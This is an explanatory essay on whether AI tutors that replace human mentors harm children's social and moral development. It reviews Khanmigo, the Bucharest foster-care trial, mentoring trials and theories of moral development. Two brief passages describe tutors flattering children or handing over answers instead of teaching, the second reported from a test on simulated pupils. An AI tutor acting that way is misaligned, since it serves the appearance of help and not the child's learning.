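# Do AI tutors that displace human mentors harm children's social and moral development?

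## What is the worry about AI tutors and human mentors?

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches a child by explaining, asking questions and giving feedback. Most current ones run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and children type or talk to them much as they would to a person. Some now do work that teachers, paid tutors and parents used to do. Researchers mostly study whether children learn more mathematics or reading this way. A separate question is how children develop socially and morally when AI tutors replace time they used to spend with adults.

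A mentor is an adult, inside or outside the family, who knows a child over time and guides both learning and conduct. Many teachers are mentors, as are grandparents and football coaches, but someone who explains fractions once and leaves is not. People who worry about AI tutors think mentors contribute a lot to children's social and moral development. Social development is growth in the ability to understand, get on with, rely on and help other people. Moral development is growth in judging right and wrong, caring about others, and acting on that judgment and care without being prompted. A child who shares her crayons because the teacher is watching may not have learned to share unprompted.

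### What happens in a session

In an invented example, Maya, who is eleven, has to solve 3(x + 4) = 27. She writes 3x + 4 = 27, gets 23/3, and asks an AI tutor whether that is right. An answer app would give her x = 5, but the tutor asks how she got rid of the brackets. She types that she multiplied by 3. The tutor asks her to write out three lots of x + 4, and she finds three x's and three 4s, which makes 3x + 12. She can now see that she hadn't multiplied the 4 by 3. She solves the equation again and gets 5, and the tutor sets her 2(x − 3) = 10 to check whether she understands.

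In a 2023 TED talk, *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*, Sal Khan explained part of how Khanmigo works. Khanmigo is the chatbot of Khan Academy, the American education nonprofit he founded. Before it replies, the model writes a note that the student never sees. In Khan's example, the model wrote that the student's answer differed from its own and that it should ask for the student's reasoning without mentioning a mistake.

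A language model does not behave this way by default. *Homework Helper or AI Tutor?* (Ler, 2026) describes a test by the software firm Comprendo, in which six leading models talked with simulated eighth-graders who held common misconceptions about algebra. Under a general instruction to be helpful, the models gave the answer away in 97 percent of conversations. Because the pupils were simulated, the figure is evidence of how the models behave, but only weak evidence about real classrooms. Still, it shows why developers have to choose an alignment target, the goal they train and configure an AI system to pursue. The target could be to resolve whatever the user asks, or it could be to leave the child able to do the next problem alone, which often calls for the opposite reply. A tutor that reliably meets its target can still be bad for a child if the developers chose the wrong one.

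Sessions also go wrong in more ordinary ways. Stanford SCALE's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* includes the story of Wendy Graham, whose daughter used a reading tutor called Amira. When the girl stumbled over the word "usually", Amira had her repeat it and spend time defining it, although she already knew what it meant and had only failed to decode the letters. Her mother could tell that decoding was the problem, as one can after years of listening to a particular child read.

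### Where children use AI tutors

AI tutoring products vary widely in how much they involve an adult. In *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), the National Student Support Accelerator, a Stanford University centre that studies tutoring, sorts the products by "relational intensity", meaning the depth and consistency of the human connection between a student and a tutor. Its categories range from human tutors with AI working behind the scenes to AI with no adult present.

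Many children use AI tutors alone at home, for homework. Tes, a British education magazine, reports that half of American students and more than 60 percent of British students have asked a chatbot for help with homework. Often this will be a general chatbot not designed for teaching. In school, a child may use an AI tutor in class alongside a teacher. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied students in 18 Tennessee middle schools who used Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions that the schools already ran. Elsewhere, a human tutor supervises the AI. Ler describes a British project in which Google and the mathematics platform Eedi had people oversee the messages that an AI drafted for pupils. In a few places, the AI is the main instructor. Tes reports the rapid growth of an American network of schools that leaves the teaching to AI-based apps.

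These settings differ in what a child could lose. Displacement occurs when using an AI tutor reduces the amount or quality of a child's contact with people. If contact stays the same or increases, the tutor is a supplement. The same product can displace contact or supplement it. If Maya does algebra with the tutor while both parents are at work, using it doesn't reduce her contact with anyone. But if her father used to work through the equations with her and now washes the dishes while she uses the tutor, she has lost twenty minutes of his attention, even though he is still in the room and her homework may be better. A decline in quality is harder to detect than a decline in quantity, because a count of hours together won't show that a nearby adult has stopped paying attention.

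Whether AI tutors displace human mentors also depends on how much children use them. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only around 15 percent of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it. A tutor that a child never opens doesn't directly displace anyone, but the child could still lose a mentor if the school had cut staff in expectation of the tutor.

### Khan's promise and Mishra's reply

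In his 2023 talk, Khan promised "every student on the planet an artificially intelligent but amazing personal tutor." He based this promise on a 1984 study by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who found that one-to-one tutoring raised students' results by two standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around the average, and researchers use it to compare gains on different tests. On a test with an average of 500 and an SD of 100, a gain of 0.2 SD is 20 points, enough to move an average child from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. Bloom's gain of two SDs would move the same child to about the 98th.

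That effect was probably too large to expect from tutoring in general. Rose Luckin, who studies educational technology at University College London, points out in Social Science Space's *AI Tutors Support 16 Percent of Learning* (2026) that Bloom's tutors were graduate students who combined tutoring with another teaching method, mastery learning, under very specific conditions. Later attempts to repeat the full effect gave mixed results. Ler cites pooled studies of human tutoring that found average gains of 0.29 to 0.37 SD, which is large by the standards of education but less than a fifth of Bloom's effect.

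Khan wanted Khanmigo to do more than teach mathematics. He recalled that his own high school had one guidance counsellor for every 200 or 300 students, and proposed Khanmigo as a counsellor, career coach and "life coach" for each student. Those roles cover much of what a mentor does. He has a point about the alternative, since a child who shares a counsellor with hundreds of others may have little mentoring to lose. He also said that teachers spend about half their time on work such as lesson planning, and that AI could let them keep that energy for themselves or put it into their dealings with students. He reported that high-school students who practised debating against the AI, without fear of judgment, felt more confident about speaking up in class. If that holds generally, AI tutors help some children engage with other people.

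The idea has disappointed before. John Bailey, a visiting fellow at the American Enterprise Institute who endorses Khan's vision, concedes in Bailey and Warner (2024), *AI Tutors*, that educators have heard predictions of personalised learning for decades. He thinks language models differ from earlier tools because they offer expertise on demand, whereas books and the internet offered information. By 2026 Khan had become somewhat less optimistic. He told Chalkbeat in *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet* that Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for a lot of students, and that the biggest lever was investment in "the human systems". He does not accept that AI tutoring has failed. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he describes a division of labour in which the AI gives immediate feedback on each problem, freeing the teacher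 to encourage a discouraged student.

Punya Mishra, a scholar of education and technology, responded to the promise of AI tutors in *What do teachers do that AI tutors cannot?* (November 2026). It was published by Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, whose readers have a stake in the answer. Mishra thinks the promise wrongly treats learning as the transfer of information and the teacher as a delivery system, which makes a tireless machine look like an obvious upgrade. His counterexample is Mrs. Sehgal, his fourth-grade science teacher in New Delhi, who noticed his interest in the subject and took the trouble to tell his mother. He writes that this changed how he saw himself and shaped his choices for years afterwards.

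In *John Dewey, Mrs. Sehgal & R.K. Joshi*, Mishra (2026) recalls another teacher, R.K. Joshi, who taught him typography and kept a paper-wrapped blade in his wallet. One morning Joshi took out the blade and, without speaking, used it to show the class what being a designer means. The lesson contained hardly any information; the students learned from watching someone who cared about the work.

Mishra is recalling his childhood after becoming an academic, and he might have become one without Mrs. Sehgal. But his story shows what a good teacher might do besides explain: she picked out one child, thought well of him, and involved another adult. A machine could imitate some of this. Khanmigo already lets parents and teachers see a child's chats, according to Khan Academy's *Sal Khan's 2023 TED Talk*, and a developer could easily add a message home about a budding interest in science. That message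 might not have done for Mishra what his teacher's did, perhaps because it matters to a child that the person who noticed him could have noticed any of thirty others instead.

Mishra doesn't oppose computers in the classroom, but he complains that the fixation on AI as a tutor has crowded out an older and better idea, the computer scientist Seymour Papert's view of the computer as a tool for children to inquire, build and express themselves. He and Khan both value the human part of teaching, but they disagree about whether a machine can take over a teacher's explaining without harming the rest of the teacher's work.

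### The worry as three claims

"AI tutors will harm children's social and moral development by displacing mentors" sounds like one claim. It is really three, and all of them must hold:

1. Human relationships cause social and moral growth (the causal claim).
2. A machine cannot supply what those relationships supply (the irreplaceability claim).
3. AI tutors reduce those relationships (the displacement claim).

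The harm is roughly the hours of contact a child loses, multiplied by the good each hour does and by the share of that good the AI fails to provide. If any of these three factors is zero, there is no harm. If a child loses two hours a week with a teacher, and the AI provides a quarter of the good those hours did, she loses the equivalent of an hour and a half a week.

If any one of the three claims is false, the worry fails. If the causal claim is false, and children turn out kind or unkind mainly through temperament or the company of other children, then losing time with a teacher might be sad but would not stunt them. If the irreplaceability claim is false, a child who talks to a machine gets whatever the adult would have given her. If the displacement claim is false, because the tutor has replaced a worksheet or an hour of being stuck, the child still has her mentors, however important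 and irreplaceable they are. Because the harm is calculated by multiplication, it can also be negative. If a tutor frees a teacher to spend more time with students, the contact lost is a negative number, and so is the harm, which means the children benefit.

The formula is crude because it treats every hour alike, though losing the only adult who has noticed a lonely boy is surely worse than losing one of ten such adults. It also leaves out harms that don't depend on displacement. A tutor that flatters a child could teach her bad habits even if she sees as much of her teachers and parents as before.

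Khan and Mishra directly conflict only over the "life coach" suggestion. Khan's point about freed time counts against the displacement claim, while Mishra's stories support the causal and irreplaceability claims. Both men could be right, in which case the effect on children depends on how schools and families use the freed time.

Others argue more flatly that human mentors are irreplaceable. Luckin, in Social Science Space, says an AI tutor cannot develop the emotional regulation a student needs to persist through difficulty, because it has no emotions and no experience of difficulty, and that this limitation is not temporary. But a tutor's lack of emotions does not by itself show that a child cannot learn emotional regulation from it. Books have no emotions either, and some children have learned a fair amount about grief from them. Her estimate that AI tutors address "perhaps 16 percent"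 of human development also calls for caution. She works from a list of 19 acts of learning, and three of 19 is 16 percent, so the figure looks like a count of categories. It does not measure how children actually develop.

### What kind of evidence could settle it

Much of the evidence about children consists of correlations, which show that two things tend to go together but not why. Children with warm teachers, say, tend to be more considerate. The warmth may make them considerate, but considerate children may also bring out the warmth, or a calm home may cause both. A randomised trial avoids this problem by deciding by lot which children, classes or schools get a treatment. The groups are then alike on average before the treatment starts, so researchers can attribute later differences to it. Oreopoulos and Low ran such a trial in Tennessee.

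To test the whole worry directly, researchers would have to randomly assign children to AI tutors or human teaching, follow them for years, and measure their friendships and conduct as well as their academic progress. Few parents would agree to random assignment, and Ler notes that a trial's result may be out of date once the model or interface changes. Evidence is limited even on learning. Susanna Loeb, who directs the Stanford centre, says in the Stanford SCALE article that no solid research yet shows AI tutoring working at scale in the United States. There is even less evidence on development. The National Student Support Accelerator finds less evidence for tutoring that involves less human contact, and lists developmental impact among the unresolved questions.

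Little evidence covers the whole chain from AI tutoring to children's social and moral development, so any answer has to combine separate kinds of research. Developmental psychologists have studied what caregivers and teachers do for children, mostly without considering AI. Other researchers have observed how children treat machines that talk. Schools and surveys can provide data on how children spend their time. Combining these findings is the weak point, because a finding about toddlers and their mothers may not apply to a twelve-year-old who loses forty minutes a week with her maths teacher.

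## How far do relationships with caregivers and teachers shape learning and social skills?

Researchers have good evidence for parts of the claim that human relationships cause children to develop socially and morally. But the best evidence comes from studies of abandoned babies in institutions. There is less evidence about the warmth between schoolchildren and their teachers, which AI tutors might reduce.

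### Attachment theory

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby (1907–90) developed the best-known account of why early relationships matter. He used "attachment" to mean a young child's lasting bond with a particular caregiver, whom the child relies on for safety while exploring.

Suppose a dog barks at a one-year-old in a park. She gets scared, cries and crawls back to her father, who picks her up and talks to her until she settles. After hundreds of episodes like this, she comes to expect that he will help when she needs him. Bowlby called this expectation an internal working model. Because she expects help, she feels safe enough to crawl off again and take another look at the dog, and one-year-olds learn a great deal by exploring.

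If her father ignores her, or comforts her one day and snaps at her the next, she learns that she can't count on him. She may stop asking for comfort, or she may cling to him and keep checking where he is, which leaves her less attention for the dog. Bowlby thought that children carry these expectations into later relationships, so a girl who could count on her father will more readily ask a teacher for help. This effect on later relationships matters most for older children and is the hardest part of his account to test.

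In the 1970s the psychologist Mary Ainsworth devised the Strange Situation, a way to observe a child's attachment to a caregiver. For about 20 minutes a child between 9 and 30 months old plays in an unfamiliar room while the caregiver and a stranger come and go. The child's reaction to the caregiver's return is especially informative. A securely attached child may cry at the separation but calms down quickly at the reunion and goes back to playing. An avoidant child tends to ignore the returning caregiver, and an ambivalent child seeks comfort but can't settle.

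If securely attached toddlers are more sociable later, the caregiver may not be the cause. A placid baby is easier to soothe and may also find it easier to make friends at six. To separate the effects of temperament and caregiving, researchers would have to assign caregivers to children at random, and a group in Romania came close to doing this.

### Foster care by lot in Bucharest

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001 with 136 children whose parents had abandoned them at or soon after birth. The children were 6 to 31 months old and lived in six institutions with about 12 children per caregiver, according to *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*. The researchers explain in AJP Audio's *Dr. Lucy King and Dr. Kathryn Humphreys* (2023) that families may well adopt children who are already doing better, so comparing adopted children with those left behind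 would have been misleading. They instead assigned the children at random by drawing identifiers from a hat. Half went to foster care and half stayed in care as usual. Bucharest had hardly any foster care at the time, so the team recruited 56 foster families, and its social workers helped the foster parents understand and respond to each child.

Ethicists have argued about the trial's design ever since. The researchers kept no child in an institution for the sake of the study, and Romanian authorities placed all but 13 of the care-as-usual children in families by age 18. The trial therefore mostly compares children placed in families early with those placed later. If anything, this probably understates the benefit of family care.

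*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* combines nearly 20 years of assessments. Foster care had its largest effect on reactive attachment disorder, in which a child rarely seeks or accepts comfort. Symptoms were 0.61 SD lower in the foster group. Symptoms of disinhibited social engagement, in which a child is overly friendly with strangers, were 0.35 SD lower, and anxiety and low mood were 0.22 SD lower. The researchers found no overall effect on attention problems, or on aggression and rule-breaking. On average across childhood, then, living with a family improved these children's ability to form bonds much more than their behavior.

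The data on attachment symptoms came from caregivers' reports, which is a weakness. A foster mother with one or two children may describe a child differently from a staff member with twelve, so some of the 0.61 may reflect who answered. *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, a review by an outside team, rated all six of the project's reports it examined as raising "some concerns" about bias.

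The IQ results are harder to attribute to reporter bias, because the children took a test. In *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022) tested 95 of the institutionalised children again at 18. Those randomly assigned to foster care scored 9 points (0.6 SD) higher on average than the others, although the programme aimed to improve caregiving rather than IQ. Both groups still scored far below a comparison group of Romanians who had grown up in their own families. The foster care group averaged 73, compared with about 95 for the family-raised group.

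Humphreys and colleagues then asked what had produced the gain. They had observed the quality of each child's care in early childhood and measured attachment security at 42 months. Statistically, care quality accounted for 49 percent of the effect on IQ and attachment security for 71 percent. The figures add up to more than 100 because good care tends to produce secure attachment, so the two overlap. This fits Bowlby's sequence, from caregivers' responses to children's expectations to learning. But children were randomly assigned to families, which provide food, schools and neighbourhoods as well as affection, and the researchers concede that they can't rule out these other influences.

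The newest follow-up, described in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026), looks more directly at social skills. It covers 93 of the participants at nearly 19. On a measure of practical and social competence, the foster group functioned at the level typical of age 15.2 and the care-as-usual group at the level typical of age 12.5. The groups differed most clearly in communication and socialising.

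Together these results make it very hard to deny that caregivers cause social development, but they are much weaker evidence about how much caregiving a child needs. Care can help severely deprived children even if more of it wouldn't help a child who already gets enough. The Bucharest children went from sharing a rotating worker with eleven others to having a family of their own. A child who does her algebra with a chatbot is not moving from a family to an institution.

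A few trials have tested smaller changes by coaching foster and adoptive parents to respond more sensitively to children who already live with them. *Parenting interventions to support parent/child attachment and psychosocial adjustment* pools four such trials that observed children's positive behaviour and finds an improvement of 0.39 SD. It pools only three for attachment security, and the estimate of 0.59 SD is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or negative. *Interventions for pre‐school children in foster care* lists several small American trials, including one with 46 children that found less avoidant attachment a month after the programme and one with 60 that found no change in problem behaviour. So better care within a family probably helps too, though most of these children had also had a hard start.

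### Mentors by lot

The relationships studied in mentoring trials are closer to what a schoolchild might lose. Big Brothers Big Sisters, the largest mentoring organisation in the United States, pairs children, mostly from poor single-parent homes, with adult volunteers. They meet a few times a month to go biking, eat out or play games. Bell and Petkova (2023), in *The Long-Term Impacts of Mentors*, note that the organisation tells volunteers not to act as tutors. This makes the programme a fairly pure test of the relationship, because any benefits are unlikely to come from tutoring.

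The first large trial started in 1991 with 1,138 young people aged 10 to 16. Half could have a mentor immediately, and the other half, the control group, had to wait 18 months. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Big Brothers Big Sisters Community-Based Mentoring* (2026) reports that by the end of the wait, those offered mentors said they had hit someone an average of 1.8 times in the past year, compared with 2.7 for the control group. Six percent had started using illegal drugs, compared with 12 percent of the control group. *Developing a typology of mentoring programmes for young people attending secondary school* adds that the group offered mentors got on better with parents and peers, but felt no better about themselves and no more socially accepted. They also lied less to their parents, according to Blueprints, a register of tested youth programmes.

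However, the researchers tested 48 outcomes and found significant benefits on only eight. If mentoring had no effect, about two of the 48 tests would still be significant by chance. Eight is more than chance would usually produce, but nobody can tell which of the eight are due to chance. The young people also reported their own behaviour to interviewers who knew which group they were in, and those who liked their mentors may have wanted to make the programme look good.

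Bell and Petkova avoided that problem by linking the participants to tax data. Two decades later, 61 percent of those offered a mentor had enrolled in college at some point, compared with 51 percent of the others. They found no clear difference in earnings, but the sample was too small to detect a moderate one. A typical pair spent surprisingly little time together, around 220 hours in total, which Bell and Petkova put at about 3 percent of the time an average parent spends with a child.

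*Randomized Controlled Trial of the Effects of the Big Brothers Big Sisters* (DuBois, Herrera and colleagues, 2025) reports a second trial, which followed 1,353 young people for four years from 2018. It compared everyone randomly selected to be eligible for a mentor through the community-based programme with everyone who was not. Those selected rated their own social skills 0.205 SD higher than the control group did. Thirty percent of them had taken part in serious fights or similar violence over the previous two and a half years, compared with 43 percent of the control group. But the two groups did not differ significantly in arrests, volunteering, or how much support they felt they had from friends and family.

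About a third of the eligible group never got a mentor, usually because the agency lost touch with the family or had no suitable volunteer. If eligibility alone had no effect on them, the gain in social skills for those who did get a mentor was about 0.205 ÷ 0.68 = 0.30 SD. This figure may be too high. DuBois chairs the organisation's research advisory committee, and both he and Herrera have worked for it as paid consultants, although they report that it had no control over the findings. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funded the trial, points out that more of the mentored group than of the control group dropped out of the surveys. If the dropouts were doing worse than those who stayed, the results would overstate the benefit of mentoring.

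Other programmes give similar averages. DuBois and colleagues pooled mentoring evaluations in 2002 and again in 2011, and found average effects of 0.18 to 0.21 SD. Raposa and colleagues (2019) pooled 70 evaluations with more than 25,000 young people and found an average of 0.21 SD. Mentoring inside schools, where sessions are shorter and often fit into a lunch break, seems to have smaller effects. *Electronic mentoring to promote positive youth outcomes for young people under 25* cites a review of school-based programmes in which the largest effect was 0.09 SD. It also cites a reanalysis of the 1991 trial in which high-risk adolescents whose match ended within three months lost self-worth. Early endings weren't randomly assigned, so some of these adolescents may already have been doing worse. Still, a child whom adults have let down before could easily take a mentor's disappearance as further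 evidence that adults are unreliable, as Bowlby would have expected.

### Teachers' effects beyond test scores

No one has randomly assigned children to affectionate and unaffectionate teachers. The nearest substitute is economists' research comparing the students of different teachers. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, Jackson (2018) examined whether some teachers change students' behaviour as well as their marks. His data, as described in his Education Next summary, *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, cover about 574,000 ninth-graders (14- and 15-year-olds) in 872 North Carolina high schools.

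Jackson built an index of behaviour from absences, suspensions, course grades and whether the student moved up to tenth grade on time. He predicted each student's score on the index from the student's earlier record and background. If a teacher's students did better than predicted year after year, he attributed the difference to the teacher. He made the same calculation for test scores. To avoid crediting a teacher for one unusually good class, he estimated each teacher's effect on a group of students from her results with other groups.

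Teachers' effects on behaviour and on test scores were only weakly related. Of the teachers in the bottom third for improving behaviour, nearly 40 percent were above average at raising test scores. A teacher one standard deviation above average at improving behaviour raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 1.46 percentage points, compared with 0.12 points for a teacher equally far above average at raising test scores. The larger effect amounts to about one extra on-time graduate for every 68 students, which is modest for one teacher in one year, but students have many teachers. *The Effects of Teacher Quality*, which also uses North Carolina records, finds that teachers who reduce suspensions and improve attendance also reduce later arrests, but it finds no relation between teachers' effects on test scores and arrests.

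Schools don't assign students to teachers randomly, so some of this could reflect which students end up with which teachers, although Jackson adjusted for many factors. A teacher who grades leniently can also raise the index without improving students' skills or behavior. But lenient grading can't make students graduate three years later or keep them from getting an arrest record.

A bigger limitation for the causal claim is that neither study measured relationships. Jackson shows that it matters which teacher students have, but not that the good teachers are warm. They might be strict, well organised, or quick to call home when a student is absent. None of the characteristics in his data, such as experience and certification, predicted which teachers improved behaviour. Kappan's *Measuring the quality of the teacher workforce* similarly argues that such measures miss deeper parts of teaching,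 such as helping students feel that they belong.

### Close relationships with teachers

Other researchers do measure the relationship, usually by asking teachers or pupils how close and how troubled it is, and then check whether the answers correlate with pupils' results. In 2011 Debora Roorda and colleagues pooled 99 studies of this kind. According to *Student Version of the Teacher–Student Relationship Inventory (S-TSRI)*, they found that the quality of the relationship had a small to medium association with achievement and a medium to large one with engagement, meaning pupils' effort and interest in school. In 2017 Roorda and colleagues tested whether engagement explains the association with achievement, so that pupils who get on with their teacher try harder and therefore learn more.

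In the newest synthesis, *The Impact of Perceived Teacher Emotional Support on Student Learning*, Fu and Zhou (2026) pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 in which students rated how emotionally supportive their teachers were. These ratings correlated at 0.259 with achievement, 0.456 with engagement and 0.463 with students' belief that they could do the work.

A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relationship. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. In a hypothetical study where closeness to the teacher correlates with social skills at r = 0.2, closeness accounts for 4 percent of the variation in social skills (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

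A correlation of 0.2 between pupils' closeness to their teachers and their social skills means that closeness accounts for 4% of the variation in those skills. If 200 pupils were split into the 100 closest to their teachers and the 100 least close, and both measures followed a bell curve, about 56 of the closer group would have above-average social skills, compared with about 44 of the other group. In a class of 30, the difference is roughly two children, too few for a teacher to notice. But a child who is one standard deviation (SD) closer to her teacher scores, on average, 0.2 SD higher on social skills. That is about as much as a mentoring programme achieves, so the link is large enough to matter if closeness causes the skills.

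Warm relationships with teachers may not be the cause of pupils' social skills, because pupils who already get on well with people may bring out the warmth in their teachers. *Bidirectional and longitudinal associations among teacher–student relationships, peer relationships, and learning engagement*, a study that followed Chinese primary pupils over time, reports that engagement in learning predicted later relationships, as well as the reverse.

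Ratings cause a separate problem when the same person fills in both questionnaires. A teacher who is fond of a boy may tick "close" on one form and "gets on well with others" on the next, however he behaves with other children. Suppose that closeness and social skills are unrelated, but the teacher's general fondness accounts for a fifth of the variation in each rating. The two ratings will then correlate at 0.2, so fondness alone could produce the invented study's entire result.

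Fu and Zhou report correlations of about 0.46 for engagement and confidence, but 0.26 for achievement. Part of the gap may arise because students usually report their own engagement and confidence, so the same person supplies both measures, while achievement usually comes from tests or grades. Part may also be real, since a kind teacher could easily do more for a student's effort than for her grammar. The lower figure is safer to reason from, but even that doesn't show which way the causation runs.

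Studies of natural mentors, the aunts, coaches and neighbours whom young people find for themselves, have the same difficulty, because likeable teenagers attract adults and may do well anyway. *Does Natural Mentoring Matter?* pools 24 studies with 63,327 participants and finds a correlation of 0.106 between having such a mentor and doing well, which accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in outcomes. The trials of assigned mentors found a similar effect of 0.21 SD, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10 when the two groups are equal in size. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the children and outcomes differ, but it gives no sign that the natural-mentor studies greatly exaggerate. No comparable set of trials exists to check the figures for teachers.

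### What an AI tutor could take away

An eleven-year-old formed her first attachments long before she used an AI tutor, and nothing in the Bucharest trial suggests that homework help could undo them. The trial also didn't test what happens when a father stops helping with equations because an AI tutor does it. The children in its control group had no families, whereas this girl still eats dinner with hers. If AI products come to occupy babies and toddlers for long stretches, the Bucharest findings will be far more relevant to those products than they are to tutoring in school subjects.

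We can roughly estimate the effect of a smaller loss from the benefits of mentoring. Suppose a twelve-year-old loses forty minutes a week with her maths teacher over a 36-week school year, or 24 hours in total. If 220 hours with a mentor produce a benefit of about 0.2 SD, and the benefit is proportional to time, 24 hours produce about 0.02 SD, enough to move an average child from the 50th to about the 51st percentile. This estimate may be too high, since her teacher was sharing those minutes with the rest of the class.

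The estimate treats every hour alike, so it could be badly wrong for particular children. A mentor gives a child a new relationship with an adult, while a child who sees her maths teacher a bit less keeps that relationship. Losing the last adult who takes an interest in her would be more like the broken mentoring matches than like losing 24 hours of contact. In a school that hands most of its teaching to software, children could lose hundreds of hours a year with teachers, well outside the range these trials tested.

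The volunteers in Big Brothers Big Sisters did no tutoring, so an AI that teaches algebra doesn't compete with them. An AI would compete with them if a school or parent accepted Khan's suggestion of an AI "life coach" and stopped looking for a human mentor. The mentoring trials are the most relevant evidence against doing that, because the mentors provided only friendship and guidance.

There is good evidence that class teachers, the people an AI tutor is most likely to displace, matter to students, but poor evidence on why. If students attend and behave because a particular adult notices when they don't, a teacher could hand over the explaining and keep most of her influence. But she would lose some of it if it comes from helping students with sums they can't do. Jackson's data can't distinguish these explanations. They do imply that if a school replaced some of her lessons with an AI tutor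 and its maths results held steady, it still wouldn't know whether students had lost anything else, because a teacher's effect on test scores reveals little about her effect on behaviour.

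## How do children acquire moral values, and does it take a human mentor?

The American mentoring trials measured fights and college enrolments. These outcomes don't show whether a child came to care about right and wrong, since a teenager may stop fighting only to stay out of trouble. The deeper change is internalisation, in which a child adopts a rule as her own and follows it even when nobody is watching. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how this happens, and some think adults play only a small part.

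### What six accounts ask of an adult

Suppose six-year-old Sam wants the swing and pushes Ali off it. Ali cries. Theorists of moral development disagree about which part of this scene Sam could learn from.

Around 1930, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget questioned children about the rules of marbles. Younger children thought adults had fixed the rules, while older ones thought players could change them if everyone agreed. Piaget thought children made this shift mostly by bargaining with each other. Sam can't bargain with an adult on equal terms, but he can with another boy, Ali, who will stop playing with him if he never takes turns.

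The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended this approach to adolescents. He gave them dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scored their reasons rather than their verdicts. He believed their reasoning improved by taking the position of each person involved in turn. According to *Conceptualizations of Knowledge in Structuring Approaches to Moral Development*, he called this "moral musical chairs".

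An AI tutor could play Kohlberg's game fairly well, because it can argue the chemist's case and then the wife's. It could take Ali's part in Piaget's account only if it wanted the swing too and could go home if Sam wouldn't share it. If Piaget was right, spending less time with adults does little harm to a child's moral development, but seeing less of other children may do a lot.

Developmental psychologists Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana think children grasp the basics of morality much earlier than Piaget and Kohlberg thought. Researchers in their tradition ask children whether an act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Young children tend to say that calling the teacher by her first name would then be fine, but pushing someone would still be wrong. *Cultivating conscience* notes that three- and four-year-olds consistently judge that hitting another child is wrong in any situation.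 According to *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy*, most children also make judgments about other people's welfare, rights and fairness by age four.

On this view, Sam can learn that pushing is wrong largely from Ali's tears, and an adult helps mainly by pointing them out. A child old enough to use an AI tutor can already tell a moral rule from a convention. The tutor could still help him with harder cases, such as whether it harms Ali to be left out of a game. But Sam probably knew that pushing Ali was wrong and did it anyway, so he needs more than knowledge.

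Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, thought that children learn much of their conduct by watching what other people do and what happens to them afterwards. In his experiments of the early 1960s, nursery-school children who saw an adult attack an inflatable doll copied the attack, and a filmed adult had about as much effect as one in the room. So the person a child copies doesn't have to be present or know the child. An AI tutor could show a child a film of children taking turns, but its own example would be more limited. It can be patient and polite with the child every day, but it can't set an example of sharing a swing because it doesn't use one.

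The psychologist Martin Hoffman stressed what an adult says to Sam afterwards. If his teacher tells him that Ali is crying because the fall hurt his arm, she connects Ali's pain with what Sam did, which Hoffman called induction. He expected the guilt this produces to return the next time Sam is tempted. If she shouts a threat instead, Sam will think about his own punishment. A language model can easily produce the teacher's explanation if it has an account of what happened at the swings. But Hoffman believed that children listen to such explanations partly because they want the adult's approval, so Sam would also have to want the model's approval.

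Work by Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, suggests that Sam's wish for approval may come from a warm bond, formed years before the push, in which parent and child respond to each other and enjoy it. *Mutually Responsive Orientation Between Mothers and Their Young Children* describes children with such a bond as "eager to embrace parental values". In this account, a machine could do the parent's work only if it responded to Sam reliably for years and he came to want to please it.

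Aristotle, who gave the oldest of these accounts, thought that people become just by doing just things, as builders learn by building. An adult makes Sam share the swing before he sees the point of it, and with enough practice he comes to enjoy sharing. Modern followers of Aristotle add that children work hardest to resemble people they admire. R.K. Joshi, the typography teacher whom Mishra remembers, influenced his students in this way. An AI tutor can supervise Sam while he practices fractions, but it would need to be with him in the playground to supervise his sharing. Sam would also need some reason to admire the tutor, which has trouble showing courage or generosity because it risks nothing and gives nothing up.

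### Kochanska's studies of conscience

Kochanska has tested her account by watching what children do. Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, review three studies that each followed about 100 families, starting when the children were babies or toddlers. To observe guilt, an experimenter hands a child an object rigged to break and says it is very special to her. When it breaks, she expresses mild regret and waits for a minute. Observers note whether the child looks away, tenses up, apologises or confesses. She then brings back an intact copy and reassures the child.

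To observe conduct, the researchers leave the child alone with attractive toys her mother has told her not to touch, or with a game she can hardly win without cheating. No adult stays in the room because the researchers are looking for early signs of internalisation.

The researchers also distinguish between a child who tidies up only while her mother keeps up the pressure and one who does it eagerly, as if it had been her own idea. Kochanska calls the second kind of obedience committed compliance. Children who showed more of it also kept rules better when they were alone. Children whose mothers relied on force and threats showed less guilt and broke more rules, even after the researchers allowed for how defiant the children were to begin with.

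Kochanska and Murray (2000), in *Mother-Child Mutually Responsive Orientation and Conscience Development*, observed 83 children at early school age. Children whose relationships with their mothers had been more responsive and cheerful in the toddler and preschool years showed more conscience, even after the study controlled for the conscience they had shown earlier.

The links at later ages are more modest. Kochanska, Kim and Boldt (2015), in *(Positive) power to the child*, followed 100 two-parent families until the children were ten, when about 80 families remained. Children who had been more securely attached to their mothers at age two had fewer behaviour problems at ten (r = −0.32), and the correlation for fathers was the same. A correlation of that size accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in behaviour problems. Whether ten-year-olds felt obliged to obey their mother's rules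 is a closer measure of internalisation, but it had no reliable relation to how secure they had been with her (r = 0.15).

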